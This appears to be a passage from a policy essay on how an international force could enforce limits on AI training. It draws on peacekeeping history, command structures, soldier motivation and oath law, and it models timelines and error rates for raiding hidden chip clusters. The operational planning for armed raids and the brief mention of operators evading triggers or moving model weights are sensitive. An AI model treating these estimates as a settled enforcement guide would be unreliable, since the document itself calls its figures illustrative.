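Contractors offer trained people at short notice. In 1995 the government of Sierra Leone hired Executive Outcomes, a South African company, to fight a rebel army. Within months, a few hundred men with helicopters drove the rebels away from the capital and the main diamond fields. The contract reportedly cost $35 million over 21 months. The company left in January 1997 under a peace agreement, and soldiers overthrew the government that May. Kofi Annan, then the UN secretary-general, said in 1998 that he had considered hiring a private firm to separate fighters from refugees in the camps for Rwandans, but concluded that the world might not be ready "to privatize peace".

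Contractors also show what happens when nobody decides in advance which courts can try them. In September 2007 guards from the American company Blackwater killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Nisour Square in Baghdad. Iraqi courts could not try them because the occupation authorities had given contractors immunity. An American jury convicted four of them seven years later, and President Trump pardoned all four in 2020.

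Urquhart's critics feared that his volunteers would look like mercenaries too (Bozickovic (1993), in *The Urquhart debate*). Urquhart replied that good leadership, strict selection and dedication to the UN's principles would prevent this. Long contracts and public accounts would also help distinguish such a force from a company that sells its services to any buyer.

### Which AI enforcement tasks would suit hired staff

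Direct recruitment is best suited to guarding monitored facilities. The host has already agreed to admit the guards, the work lasts for years, and a failure to send replacements would leave a gate unguarded. If each of the 4,000 guards in the earlier estimate for 200 sites left after five years, the employer would need 800 recruits a year and, at the Legion's acceptance rate, about 6,400 applicants a year. Judging by Frontex's first campaign, that number is realistic. Like Frontex officers, the guards could have international contracts and be subject to local courts, but the host should not be able to order them away from the chips.

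Escorting inspectors is close to what Lie wanted his guards to do, and a few hundred people could handle it. They could also secure a site during an inspection if local police came with them to make arrests. The body would do better to counter smuggling by hiring investigators and leaving seizures to national authorities.

A small response unit could disable a site defended by a company or criminal group, if the host state consented or could not stop the unit. Its main advantage over borrowed troops is speed, since it would not have to wait for several parliaments to vote. But the unit would still need a quick decision from the council, intelligence from governments and permission to fly.

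None of this could be ready within the 120 days the MIRI draft allows for consolidating chips, since the EU gave Frontex more than seven years to build its corps. The first guards would have to come from national police forces and armies, perhaps in the mixed teams described earlier. The international body could replace them site by site as its own recruits finished training, and decide later whether it also needed a response unit.

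## Building the chain of command

Even if an enforcement force later recruited its own personnel, it would start with soldiers and police officers from national services. Their governments would keep most of the authority over them, so a council's orders would have to pass through officers who also answer to their home governments.

### What a government hands over

Armies divide authority over soldiers into degrees. Full command covers everything, including missions, training, pay and discipline, and only a soldier's own country can hold it. Operational command lets an international commander give units new missions and regroup them. *Operational control*, an entry in the Estonian dictionary portal Sõnaveeb, defines this narrower power in English as authority to direct a unit in specific tasks, "usually limited by function, time, or location", but not to split the unit and use its parts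 separately. A government delegates operational command or operational control through a formal transfer of authority.

Suppose Finland lends a company of military engineers for six months to disable prohibited data centres in one region. A sergeant in the company leads a team of ten who know how to shut down power systems.

| Decision about the sergeant | Under operational command | Under operational control |
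|---|---|---|
| Send her company to another site in the region | The international commander decides | The international commander decides |
| Give her company a different job, such as guarding a port | The international commander decides | Finland must agree |
| Attach her team alone to a Kenyan unit | The international commander decides | Finland must agree |
| Punish her for disobeying | Only Finland can | Only Finland can |
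| Send her home | The commander can ask, and Finland can do it at any time | The commander can ask, and Finland can do it at any time |

The UN normally receives only operational control. A response unit would work better under operational command, because its commander might need to send the sergeant's team to one building and the rest of her company to another.

### From the council to the unit

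An order to disable a site would pass through at least six steps, and a government could interfere at each.

| Step | How a government can delay or refuse |
|---|---|
| 1. The council authorises the operation | Vote against it, or use a veto if it has one |
| 2. Officials write the rules of engagement, which state when soldiers may use force | Insist on vague wording |
| 3. Finland transfers authority over the company | Delay the transfer, or attach caveats |
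| 4. The force commander orders the company to fly | Withhold aircraft, or close its airspace |
| 5. The senior Finnish officer receives the order | Tell the officer to consult Helsinki first |
| 6. The company reaches the site | Tell the officer to stay outside, or to withdraw |

A caveat is a restriction on what the commander may order a contingent to do. It may be a written rule, such as a ban on leaving one province, or an instruction that the commander discovers only when the contingent declines a task. Many contingents also have a "red card holder", an officer who can refuse an order on their government's behalf.

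A government that does not want to oppose an operation openly can vote for it and obstruct it later. Other governments can easily see a vote against the operation, but a refusal further down the chain of command is easier to disguise as a fuel shortage or a slow reply from headquarters.

### One state in command: Korea from 1950

The simplest design gives the whole command to one country. After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the Security Council recommended that UN members place their troops under a unified command led by the United States, and allowed that command to fly the UN flag. The Soviet Union was boycotting the Council, so it could not veto the resolution. President Truman appointed General Douglas MacArthur, who took his orders from Washington and sent reports to the UN. Sixteen countries eventually contributed combat troops, and South Korea put its army under MacArthur.

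This arrangement was fast. American soldiers were already fighting on 5 July, two days before the Council recommended the unified command. But the other contributors could influence the war only by persuading the United States. In November 1950, allied objections helped stop an American plan to let pilots chase enemy aircraft into China. In June 1952, however, American aircraft bombed power stations near the Chinese border without warning Britain, whose defence minister had just visited Korea.

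Even this command had limits. South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, opposed the armistice the United States was negotiating, and in June 1953 he had South Korean guards release about 25,000 prisoners of war whose fate was part of the talks.

China fought the UN Command in Korea and is very unlikely to accept another American-led force, this time to enforce AI limits. A neutral country might be acceptable to both China and the United States, but few have enough transport aircraft or intelligence capabilities to lead an operation far from home.

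### Contingents that answered to their capitals: Somalia in 1993

The UN mission that took over in Somalia in May 1993 formally had a single commander, the Turkish general Çevik Bir. On 5 June militiamen killed 24 Pakistani peacekeepers, and the Security Council called for the arrest of those responsible. UN officials blamed the faction leader Mohamed Farah Aidid. Italy, which had one of the largest contingents, preferred to negotiate with Aidid's side. Its general, Bruno Loi, consulted the government in Rome about his orders. When the UN asked Italy to replace him, Italy refused.

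A UN commission of inquiry concluded in 1994 that Bir did not effectively control several contingents, because they sought orders from their governments before carrying out his. Those governments had agreed to a relief mission that then turned into a manhunt, so their caution is understandable. But Bir could not plan an operation without knowing who would take part.

The United States kept its main combat units outside the UN command. Bir's deputy, the American general Thomas Montgomery, also led the US forces in Somalia. American supply troops served under UN operational control, while a quick reaction force stayed under American control. A third group, Task Force Ranger, arrived in August to capture Aidid. Its commander, General William Garrison, reported to US Central Command in Florida rather than to Montgomery.

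Garrison ordered the raid of 3 October, in which militiamen shot down two helicopters and 18 Americans died. American politicians often blamed the UN, although UN officers had neither planned nor ordered the raid. Separate chains of command had kept the raid secret even from the crews of the Malaysian armoured vehicles and Pakistani tanks that were needed for the rescue when it failed, and the rescue column took hours to assemble.

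### Two organisations that had to agree: Bosnia

In June 1993 the Security Council allowed NATO aircraft to support UN peacekeepers in six "safe areas" in Bosnia. NATO and the UN both had to approve each attack, which officials called the "dual key" arrangement. At first only the secretary-general could give the UN's approval, but he later let his special representative, Yasushi Akashi, approve air support for peacekeepers under attack. UN officials had good reason to hesitate, because their lightly armed soldiers were scattered among Bosnian Serb forces that could retaliate.

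French peacekeepers under fire near Bihać asked for air support in March 1994, but approval took hours and the aircraft never attacked. In May 1995 NATO bombed an ammunition depot near Pale, and Bosnian Serb forces then took more than 300 peacekeepers hostage. UN commanders became even more reluctant to ask for air support.

Bosnian Serb forces began their final attack on the safe area of Srebrenica on 6 July 1995. The Dutch battalion there asked for air support several times. On the evening of 10 July the UN force commander, the French general Bernard Janvier, put off a decision. The Dutch expected air strikes early the next morning, but headquarters was waiting for a request in the proper form. Aircraft that had been circling since dawn returned to Italy to refuel. Janvier and Akashi gave their approval around midday, and two Dutch F-16s dropped bombs at about 2.40 p.m., when the town was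 already falling.

After the attackers threatened to kill captured Dutch soldiers, the Dutch government asked for the strikes to stop, and they did. Bosnian Serb forces then murdered about 8,000 men and boys. Earlier strikes might not have saved the town, but under the dual key, a delay by either organisation was enough to prevent them.

Later that month, governments gave the UN's key to military commanders. On 28 August a mortar attack killed 43 people in Sarajevo. The British general Rupert Smith, acting for Janvier, approved air strikes after checking that the last exposed peacekeepers were leaving Goražde, and NATO began a major bombing campaign in less than two days. The UN and NATO still both had to agree, but the officers who held the keys could speak directly and had moved out the peacekeepers most likely to be taken hostage.

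The MIRI draft would give the United States and China a similar dual key on its Executive Council, so either could block a decision. If they ever used the Council to command troops, they should approve the operation once and leave later decisions to the commander. Requiring both to consent again at each step would repeat the worst feature of the Bosnian system.

### Caveats in Afghanistan

NATO led the international force in Afghanistan from 2003 to 2014. Contributing governments imposed dozens of caveats that limited where commanders could send their contingents and what those contingents could do. Germany, for example, kept most of its soldiers in the comparatively quiet north and for years kept them out of offensive operations. When Canadian and other troops fought a large battle near Kandahar in September 2006, several allies would not move soldiers south to help.

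In *NATO in Afghanistan* (2014), the political scientists David Auerswald and Stephen Saideman found that a country's form of government explained much of the difference in how contributors restricted their troops. In presidential systems and single-party parliamentary governments, one leader usually decides, so the restrictions depend on that leader's aims. President Jacques Chirac kept French troops mostly around Kabul, but his successor, Nicolas Sarkozy, sent them to fight in the more dangerous east.

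Coalition governments usually imposed more caveats, because parties that disagreed about the war could compromise by sending troops with restrictions. Left-leaning coalitions were the most restrictive. Denmark's right-leaning government depended on several parties but gave its soldiers wide freedom, and the country suffered heavy losses for its size. Auerswald and Saideman thought public opinion and the threat to each country explained less.

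These findings come from one war and fairly few countries. They are also little help to an AI council choosing long-term contributors, because an election can replace a single-party government with a coalition. Undisclosed caveats pose the greatest danger, so the council could instead require governments to submit every caveat in writing before the transfer of authority, and assign tasks accordingly. A contingent barred from entering a defended building, for example, could still guard the road.

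### Why UN troops held back

The UN's internal watchdog, the Office of Internal Oversight Services, studied how often peacekeepers protected civilians from attack. Its report, *Evaluation of the implementation and results of protection of civilians mandates* (2014), examined 507 incidents from 2010 to 2013 that the secretary-general had reported to the Security Council. Missions reported an immediate military or political response to only 101 of them (20%). The rate ranged from 68% in Abyei, a territory that Sudan and South Sudan both claim, to less than 10% in Haiti and South Sudan. In the ten deadliest attacks, no mission reported any response during the attack.

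In most of the 80% of attacks without a reported response, no peacekeepers were at the site and none arrived during the attack, so most of these cases were not refusals. Some responses may also have gone unreported. But when troops were present, they almost never used force. Only four of the missions reported ever firing a warning shot.

The investigators held 170 interviews with officials, officers and others, and found several reasons for this:

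- Members of the Security Council and governments that supplied troops disagreed about when soldiers should use force.
- Some governments had imposed written or unwritten caveats, and field commanders asked their capitals for advice even when it conflicted with orders from the mission.
- Officers were unsure whether they could act without the host country's army, or against it.
- Missions thought they had too few soldiers, weapons and aircraft.
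- Soldiers feared a court martial or the loss of benefits if they used too much force. One interviewee said there were "no penalties for inaction".

The watchdog found no case in which a mission had told the Security Council that a unit disobeyed its force commander. Officers reportedly preferred to stay on good terms with the contingents. The watchdog recommended that missions report every refusal to obey to headquarters. The UN's peacekeeping department objected that serious problems with command were "exceedingly rare" and that the study had undervalued political work, escorts and shelter. The claim that such problems are rare is hard to assess, because the watchdog's complaint was that missions did not report refusals.

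More resources might help less than commanders expect. The International Peace Institute's *OIOS Factsheet* (2020) describes a finding by the UN Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) that challenged the common view that missions respond poorly because they lack resources. OIOS's *Inspection of the performance of missions’ operational responses to Protection of Civilians* (2018) says the office's 2017 review had again found that failure to respond was a central issue.

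Clear reporting on a force's failures can lead a country to withdraw its troops. After fighting in South Sudan's capital, Juba, in July 2016, an independent UN investigation found that contingents from China, Ethiopia, Nepal and India had received conflicting orders and had not operated under one command. The secretary-general dismissed the Kenyan force commander, and Kenya announced that it would withdraw its troops in protest.

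A clear mandate may make soldiers more willing to act. In March 2013 the Security Council authorised a special brigade in eastern Congo to carry out "targeted offensive operations", and the M23 rebel group surrendered later that year. The watchdog treated this as evidence that precise wording matters most. But the brigade's troops came from South Africa, Tanzania and Malawi, whose governments had already decided to fight the rebels, so the wording alone cannot explain the result.

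### What the United States allows

Seven months after the Mogadishu raid, the Clinton White House set American policy on foreign commanders in *U.S. Policy on Reforming Multilateral Peace Operations* (1994), usually called PDD-25. Under it, the president never gives up command of American forces. He may place units under a UN commander's operational control, case by case, for an operation the Security Council has authorised. He is less likely to do this the larger the American role, and major combat operations should ordinarily stay under American command or be conducted through NATO or another coalition.

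American officers under UN control may still report to their superiors at home. If they think a UN order is illegal or outside the agreed mandate and cannot resolve this with the UN commander, they refer the order to those superiors. The United States may end its participation at any time, and it alone disciplines its soldiers.

Some members of Congress wanted a stricter rule. One proposal, which the Justice Department analysed, would have denied Defense Department funds to American units under UN operational control if the senior UN commander was a foreigner, or an American who was not an active-duty officer. It did not become law.

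President Obama's memorandum *United States Support to United Nations Peace Operations* (2015) repeated that the president keeps command but may give a foreign commander operational control. It left PDD-25 in effect wherever the two documents did not conflict. No later president appears to have published a replacement, so this is probably still the rule.

American troops could therefore serve under a foreign officer in an AI enforcement force, but their government would expect to be told about doubtful orders and to keep the right to withdraw them. PDD-25 covers UN commanders and operations authorised by the Security Council, so putting troops under a separate AI council would need a new presidential decision. China also places its peacekeepers under UN operational control, but its army answers to the Communist Party, which is unlikely to give up more authority than Washington would.

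### A command design for an AI enforcement force

Suppose intelligence services find a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s in a country without nuclear weapons. At 40% utilisation, the cluster would take about 69 hours to reach 10^24 FLOP. For the table, we assume that they find it in the first hour of the run and that a unit needs 36 hours to load, fly and drive to the site. The other times in the table are illustrative.

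| Stage | Ordinary path | Faster path |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the evidence | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Council decides | 24 hours | Decided in advance |
| Capitals answer | 48 hours | 6 hours, while the unit loads |
| Travel | 36 hours | 36 hours |
| Unit arrives | Hour 120 | Hour 48 |

The ordinary path would bring the unit to the site two days after the run ended. The faster path would leave 21 hours to spare, but it would still fail if the investigators found the cluster a day late, or if the run took only 28 hours, the shorter time assumed earlier.

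**Pre-agreed triggers.** The council would decide before any crisis which evidence allows the commander to send troops. The trigger might be two independent kinds of evidence that a site holds thousands of undeclared chips. The host would receive notice as the unit began to move and would have 24 hours to admit inspectors, as in the MIRI draft. The commander could order soldiers to enter only if the host refused and the case still met the agreed conditions. This saves a day of debate. But a cheat who knows the trigger can try to stay just below it, and the notice gives a cheat time to copy the model's weights elsewhere.

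**A time limit on national objections.** Contributing governments would have six hours after the movement order to withdraw their own soldiers, with a written explanation, and silence would count as consent. By hour 18 the commander would know which soldiers were available. A government that was unsure might object to protect itself, and some parliaments could not meet in time. A treaty could not stop a government from recalling its soldiers later, but it could discourage late refusals by charging that government for the flight and reporting the refusal to the whole council.

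A single officer would direct every armed unit enforcing the agreement in the area, including any national special forces. Troops who might have to rescue a raiding party would then know about the raid beforehand, unlike in Mogadishu. The officer should come from neither the United States nor China, and preferably from a country that supplies troops. The Middle East Institute's *New Questions on the International Stabilization Force for Gaza* (2026) warned that the United States might face tough questions about its role there, because it supplies the commander but no troops inside the territory. With a single commander, however, nobody else may be able to correct a bad decision.

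A legal adviser employed by the international body would review the plan during the flight and could suspend the order to enter only if it was illegal or exceeded the mandate. PDD-25 lets American officers refer an order upward on the same grounds. One adviser with a one-hour deadline could replace several national lawyers who each consult a ministry. The adviser might add one more veto, or might approve everything under pressure. The council could reduce both risks by requiring written reasons and reviewing them afterwards.

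Legal advice cannot correct false information. In September 2009 the German colonel Georg Klein ordered an air strike on two fuel lorries that the Taliban had hijacked near Kunduz in Afghanistan. He relied heavily on one informant, who said that no civilians were present. To obtain the aircraft, Klein falsely said that his troops were in contact with the enemy. He also turned down the pilots' suggestion to fly low over the crowd first as a warning. The bombs killed around 100 people, many of them civilians. German caveats did not prevent the mistake, because Klein had the authority to call for aircraft himself.

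The trigger therefore matters more than any later check. Suppose intelligence services suspect 1,000 sites, of which 50 are training prohibited models. One kind of evidence, such as power readings, flags 90% of the sites that are training these models and 5% of those that are not. Acting on that evidence alone would lead to missions against 45 sites in the first group and about 48 in the second, so more than half the missions would be mistakes. Requiring a second, independent kind of evidence with the same error rates would reduce those numbers to about 40 and two, but the number of prohibited training sites missed would rise from five to about ten.

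The two kinds of evidence must be independent. A satellite analyst and an intelligence officer who both rely on the same informant provide only one kind. Even with two good sources, the suspicion may be mistaken, and the operator might be running an existing model for a hospital. If the mistake is discovered while the unit is still in the air, the council loses the cost of the flight and some credibility, but if the unit has already forced its way in, people may be dead. The commander should therefore launch the unit on the first solid evidence, look for an innocent explanation during the flight, and turn back if inspectors find one.

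## What would make soldiers commit

Once an order reaches the unit, its soldiers still have to carry it out. They must commit separately to enlisting in the force, deploying when it calls them, obeying an order that could get them killed, and using force against people who have not attacked them.

People often make one of these commitments but not the next. Far fewer foreigners served in Ukraine's international legion than applied, and UN peacekeepers who deployed to dangerous places rarely used force to protect civilians. Polls are even weaker evidence of what people would do. In a Gallup International poll of 45 countries in late 2023, only 32% of respondents in the European Union said they would fight for their own country. Fewer would presumably fight for an AI treaty, though people may change their minds when a danger is close.

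### Comrades and causes

Much of the research on why soldiers obey dangerous orders starts from the German army of the Second World War, which kept fighting after it had lost any real hope of winning. *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II*, by the American sociologists Shils and Janowitz (1948), used interrogations of German prisoners to investigate why. It concluded that a soldier fought on as long as his squad gave him companionship and respect and his officers looked after him. Deserters had often never fitted into their units. Nazi convictions mattered "only to a very slight extent" (quoted by the historian Stephen Fritz in an extract on Library of Social Science's *Great Authors on World War II*, 2016).

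Prisoners had a reason to play down their politics to their captors. Shils and Janowitz also estimated that 10 to 15% of enlisted men were committed Nazis, who helped hold the others together.

The historian Omer Bartov challenged the small-group theory in *Hitler's Army* (1991). German units on the Eastern Front lost men so quickly that squads seldom stayed together long enough to form strong ties, yet the units kept fighting. Bartov attributed this to Nazi indoctrination, fear of Soviet revenge and brutal discipline, including some 15,000 executions. A shared cause can also strengthen comradeship, and Fritz combines the two explanations in the extract on Library of Social Science. The Nazis promised a national community without class divisions, which many Germans believed had existed in the trenches of the First World War, and the army thought this idea would make its units more cohesive.

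Records of what soldiers did are more reliable than what they told interviewers. The economists Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn studied the service records of more than 30,000 Union soldiers in the American Civil War. Men were less likely to desert from companies whose members had similar ages, occupations and birthplaces, and this similarity mattered more than signs of commitment to the cause. Teams of mixed nationality may therefore be more prone to desertion, although the French Foreign Legion shows that long training can overcome such differences.

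Loyalty to comrades can also make soldiers disobey. In September 1943, British soldiers landed at Salerno in Italy expecting to rejoin their old divisions, but officers assigned them to other units. About 190 kept refusing to go, and a court martial convicted them of mutiny. Shils and Janowitz thought that ties within the company helped explain both why German soldiers fought and why they surrendered. An enforcement force should therefore replace whole teams where it can, rather than fill gaps with strangers.

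### Whether soldiers need to like each other

For the U.S. Army War College's *Why They Fight* (2003), Leonard Wong and his colleagues interviewed Iraqi prisoners and American soldiers who had just fought in Iraq. They concluded that American soldiers still fought for each other. Close ties made soldiers feel responsible for the group and confident that someone was looking out for them.

MacCoun, Kier and Belkin (2006), in *Does Social Cohesion Determine Motivation In Combat?*, disagree. They distinguish social cohesion, how much the members of a unit like each other, from task cohesion, their shared commitment to the job, and argue that units perform well because of task cohesion. A 1994 review by the psychologists Brian Mullen and Carolyn Copper supports them. It combined 49 studies of groups, many of them civilian, and found that commitment to the task predicted performance much better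 than liking did. It also found that success had a stronger effect on cohesion than cohesion had on success.

The dispute mattered politically because Belkin was campaigning to end the ban on gay Americans serving openly, and the ban's supporters said open service would damage cohesion. Wong defended his conclusion in the same issue of the journal. Two other researchers, Anthony King and Guy Siebold, then argued about where cohesion comes from. King thought soldiers hold together mainly because they have drilled the same procedures until each can predict what the others will do. Siebold thought personal trust was indispensable.

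Hard training probably produces both skill and trust, so these positions are compatible in practice. If task cohesion matters more, American and Chinese guards would not need to like each other to protect a data centre well. But they would need to believe in the job, and many people doubt that an illegal training run endangers anyone.

In *Why They Fight* (not Wong's study of the same title), Pawinski and Chami (2019) apply self-determination theory, which separates what people do because they endorse it from what they do under pressure. Loyalty to comrades can be either kind of motive. One soldier may enter a building because she believes in the mission, and another because he would be ashamed to let his team go in alone. Their commander sees no difference on the day, but the soldier who acted from shame may be less likely to sign another contract.

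### Soldiers in international forces

The American sociologist Charles Moskos spent October 1969 to May 1970 with the UN force that kept Greek and Turkish Cypriots apart. *Conflict in a Peacekeeping Organization* (Moskos, 1970) draws on interviews with 100 officers, almost a third of the force's officers. Moskos rarely found real hostility between nationalities, and officers complained more about unequal pay. A British officer said his men earned £10 a week while a Swede two miles away earned £30 for the same work. Swedish and Danish soldiers received UN allowances of about $100 a month, and their officers about $330, but the British received none.

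Another difficulty was that only an officer's own army could promote him. One staff officer tried to extend his tour, and the UN encouraged him, but his army sent him home. He resigned soon afterwards.

Many of the officers wanted more freedom to use force. A Canadian complained of having come "with our hands tied behind our backs". An Irish officer approved of Finnish troops who had threatened to shoot an entire village after someone fired at one of their soldiers. The threat was grossly unlawful, and a force that raids data centres would have to keep out officers who admired it. However, Moskos deliberately looked for conflict and acknowledged that this distorted his account.

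In *Peace Soldiers*, his 1976 book based on the same fieldwork, Moskos concluded that soldiers learned restraint on the job. They did not need internationalist beliefs to do the work, and serving in Cyprus did not give them such beliefs.

Laura Miller, who studied American soldiers in Macedonia in the 1990s, found that they disliked the boredom and close supervision more than peacekeeping itself. David Segal and his colleagues found that American paratroopers in the Sinai desert in 1982 were also bored but did what the mission required. Volker Franke surveyed cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and found them more committed to combat than to peacekeeping. A force enforcing AI limits would need people who can tolerate years of checking vehicles, so its recruiters should turn away applicants who mainly want to fight. Some people are also drawn to peacekeeping by adventure, a common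 motive among the Italian soldiers Fabrizio Battistelli surveyed about missions in the early 1990s.

The German-Netherlands Corps is closer to a merged force. René Moelker, Joseph Soeters and Ulrich vom Hagen reviewed ten years of research on it in 2007 and concluded that mutual sympathy helped Germans and Dutch work together. But the research mainly covered cooperation in offices, barracks and exercises, which is much easier than obeying a foreign officer under fire. Eurocorps, a multinational headquarters, has commanded NATO-led forces in Kosovo and Afghanistan, but it supplied mostly staff officers, so its record is a poor guide to how ordinary soldiers would behave.

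On this evidence, professional duty explains more of soldiers' behaviour in international forces than internationalist belief does. But almost all of these soldiers were sent by their national armies. A force that recruited directly could not draw on duty to a country, and would depend more on pay, training and belief in the mission.

### The medic who refused UN insignia

In August 1995 the US Army ordered a battalion based in Germany to join a UN force in Macedonia, which was trying to keep the Yugoslav wars from spreading. The soldiers were to add a blue UN cap and shoulder patch to their American uniforms. Michael New, a 22-year-old medic, believed that wearing them would transfer his allegiance to the UN without his consent. His prosecution for refusing was the first of its kind, according to the Associated Press article *GI Who Won't Don U.N. Colors Charged*.

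New's superiors tried to persuade him to comply. According to Toomey's judgment for the Army appeal court in *United States v. New*, the battalion commander met him three times and had a military lawyer brief the whole unit on the legality of the mission. The lawyer did not discuss the changes to the uniform, and New asked no questions. He handed in two uniforms for alteration, but on 10 October he came to the parade in an ordinary uniform, and later that morning he refused a second chance to change. He was the only one of the battalion's 550 members to refuse, according to Chronicles, a magazine that sympathised with him.

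A court martial convicted New of disobeying a lawful order and gave him a bad-conduct discharge but no prison sentence. His lawyers made five main arguments.

| New's argument | How the courts answered |
|---|---|
| The deployment was illegal because President Clinton had misdescribed it to Congress. | This was a political question for the president and Congress, which a military court should not decide. |
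| The cap and patch broke the Army's uniform rules. | Commanders may change uniforms for safety, and visible UN insignia could protect the soldiers. |
| The Constitution bars gifts from foreign states without Congress's consent. | The items were not gifts and did not come from a foreign government. |
| Serving the UN would be involuntary servitude. | An order to wear the insignia did not amount to servitude. |
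| The order broke his enlistment contract. | The order broke no term of his service. |

New also went to the civilian courts before his trial, but they told him to finish his military appeals first. The Supreme Court declined to intervene in March 1998, as Deseret News' *Ex-soldier who refused to wear U.N. uniform is back in court* reported. The Army's appeal court ruled against him in 1999, and the highest military court did the same in 2001.

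Crawford (2001) held, in the highest military court's main opinion in *United States v. Michael G. New*, that soldiers must presume an order lawful and may not refuse it because of their conscience or their own reading of the law. Judge Effron agreed, but noted that New could object by making a formal complaint, going to an inspector general or writing to members of Congress, with legal protection against reprisals. New had met several legislators before he refused the order.

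The case ended in a civilian appeal court in May 2006. In *United States ex rel. Michael G. New v. Donald H. Rumsfeld*, Williams (2006) found no fundamental error in the military rulings and called the argument about foreign gifts "a stretch at best".

The rulings were narrow. The courts held that a soldier on trial for disobedience could not challenge the deployment's legality, but they never decided whether it was legal. The trial judge also found that American officers had kept command throughout. If soldiers joined a force that did replace national command, judges would face the question of allegiance that New thought he was raising.

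New's objection had nothing to do with danger, and he trained with his unit until shortly before it left. A force could avoid some refusals like his by letting lent soldiers wear their national uniforms with a removable armband.

### Oaths and unlawful orders

American enlisted soldiers swear to defend the Constitution and to obey the president and their officers, in accordance with military law. Most British recruits swear allegiance to the monarch. German professional soldiers swear to serve the Federal Republic loyally and to defend the rights and freedom of the German people. From 1934, German soldiers swore unconditional obedience to Adolf Hitler personally, and some officers later gave that oath as a reason for not joining plots against him.

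UN peacekeepers in national contingents take no oath to the UN, but UN staff promise to act only in the organisation's interests and to refuse instructions from any government. A guard hired directly by an AI enforcement body could make the same promise, but a soldier lent by her government could not, because that government keeps full command of her. She could instead pledge to obey the force commander's lawful orders within a written mandate, while keeping her national oath.

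An oath to the international body would show a soldier which authority to follow when orders conflict, most painfully when the target is her own country. It would not protect her from her own government's courts unless the treaty required every party to recognise the oath and not punish her for keeping it.

No oath requires a soldier to commit an obvious crime. In 1956 Israeli border police killed nearly 50 Arab villagers of Kafr Qasim, many of whom were coming home from work unaware of a new curfew. The court that convicted the police said a manifestly unlawful order has a black flag flying over it. The treaty of the International Criminal Court treats all orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful, so a soldier cannot use such an order as a defence.

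American courts require soldiers to refuse an order only when there is "no rational doubt" that the act is criminal, a phrase Crawford quotes from an earlier case. Entering a data centre under a disputed mandate would rarely meet this test, so an American soldier would probably have to obey. But the soldier would have to refuse an order to shoot an unarmed technician who will not stop a training run, unless a court accepted that the run itself was about to kill people. International standards for police allow intentional killing only when it is unavoidable to protect life, and the law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilians who are not taking part in the fighting.

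German law gives more weight to conscience. In 2003 Major Florian Pfaff stopped working on army software because he feared it would support the invasion of Iraq. A military court demoted him, but the Federal Administrative Court ruled in 2005 that freedom of conscience protected him. If a German and an American in the same team both refused to enter a data centre on grounds of conscience, the German might win in court, while the American would probably lose. Legal advisers should explain these differences to the commander before the unit deploys.

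### Eight conditions for commitment

No AI enforcement force has operated, so evidence about what would make soldiers more willing to commit to one has to come from other missions. The grades in the table show how well that evidence supports each condition.

| Condition | Commitment it affects most | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear legality | Deploying and using force | Britain's most senior officer asked for a clear assurance that invading Iraq was legal before the 2003 war. UN officers hesitated when they were unsure of their authority. | Moderate for commanders, weak for other ranks |
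| Credible evidence of danger | Enlisting and obeying dangerous orders | Bartov found that ideology helped German units keep fighting, and belief in the cause reduced desertion somewhat in the Civil War. | Weak, because AI danger is a different kind of cause |
| Trusted commanders | Obeying dangerous orders | Reuven Gal's surveys of Israeli soldiers linked morale to confidence in their commanders. | Moderate |
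| Shared training | Obeying dangerous orders | Groups that are committed to a task perform better at it, and mixed crews have learned to work together. | Moderate |
| Fair risk | Deploying and obeying dangerous orders | Armies drawn from groups that the state treated unequally suffered more desertion. | Moderate |
| Pay and care for families | Enlisting | American studies repeatedly find that higher pay and bonuses bring in more recruits. | Strong for enlisting, weak for the rest |
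| Legal protection | Using force | Peacekeepers told UN investigators that they feared a court martial for using too much force. | Weak |
| A way to object | Deploying and using force | New had several ways to object but still disobeyed. | Weak |

The evidence on sharing risk fairly comes from Jason Lyall's *Divided Armies* (2020), which covers 250 conventional wars since 1800. Lyall studied inequality between ethnic groups within an army, but an international force could have a similar problem. According to a 2019 estimate, about 92% of UN peacekeepers came from Africa, Asia and Latin America, while richer countries paid most of the cost. If the United States and China chose the targets and Ghanaian or Nepalese soldiers took the casualties, the soldiers would have good reason to resent it. Countries that vote for a raid could be required to supply some of the people who enter the building,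 unless their nationality would make the raid more dangerous.

Equal pay for equal work would remove the complaint that Moskos heard in Cyprus. If the body topped up every soldier's pay to one international rate, a poor country's army could not keep most of the money. Families should also know before deployment who will pay a pension if the soldier dies, since a government that opposed the mission might refuse.

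Soldiers who are given a way to object may not use it. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion in occupied Poland offered its older men the chance to stay out of a massacre of Jews in Józefów. Of almost 500 men, only about a dozen accepted at first. The historian Christopher Browning thought pressure to conform was a major reason. A useful procedure would let soldiers object privately to someone outside their unit, before they had to choose in front of their comrades.

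### A danger that soldiers cannot see

Peacekeepers can see the civilians they protect, but soldiers who raid a data centre would find only computers and perhaps a few frightened technicians. Even if the raid prevented a disaster, critics could say that there would have been no disaster anyway.

Good evidence of a violation would only partly help soldiers commit. In the earlier example with two independent kinds of evidence, about 40 of 42 missions went to the right kind of site, so a soldier could be about 95% sure that the site was breaking the rules. But suppose only one rule-breaking run in 100 would have ended in catastrophe. The 42 missions would then prevent 0.4 catastrophes on average, or one for every 105 missions, and nobody would know which mission had prevented it. The raids might still be worthwhile if a catastrophe would kill millions, but that would be hard to argue to a soldier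 whose friend died on a mission that probably prevented nothing.

Soldiers have acted against distant dangers before. The Israeli pilots who bombed the Osirak reactor were trying to prevent Iraq from getting a nuclear weapon. But they thought such a weapon would threaten their own country, and their government had identified a single target. An international force would ask soldiers from countries such as Kenya or Finland to take similar risks because of a computer program that might harm everyone.

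Armed forces sometimes handle this problem by discouraging questions. In 1973 Harold Hering, a US Air Force major learning to launch nuclear missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him, on the grounds that he did not need to know. An enforcement force could not rely on this approach, because its soldiers would see public arguments about whether the danger was real, and one mistaken raid on a hospital could make them doubt every later briefing.

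The force could instead let soldiers choose a few representatives with security clearance, who would question the inspectors and read the secret evidence during the flight. The representatives could tell the other soldiers whether the evidence matched the commander's account, but they would not vote on the mission. The force should also explain the general danger during training, with critics of AI limits present, so that recruits who are still unconvinced can leave before anyone depends on them.

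Planners can also reduce how often soldiers have to use force against people who have not attacked. For example, if technicians can cut the power from outside a building, soldiers do not need to remove the engineers inside by force.

### A survey experiment and a pilot unit

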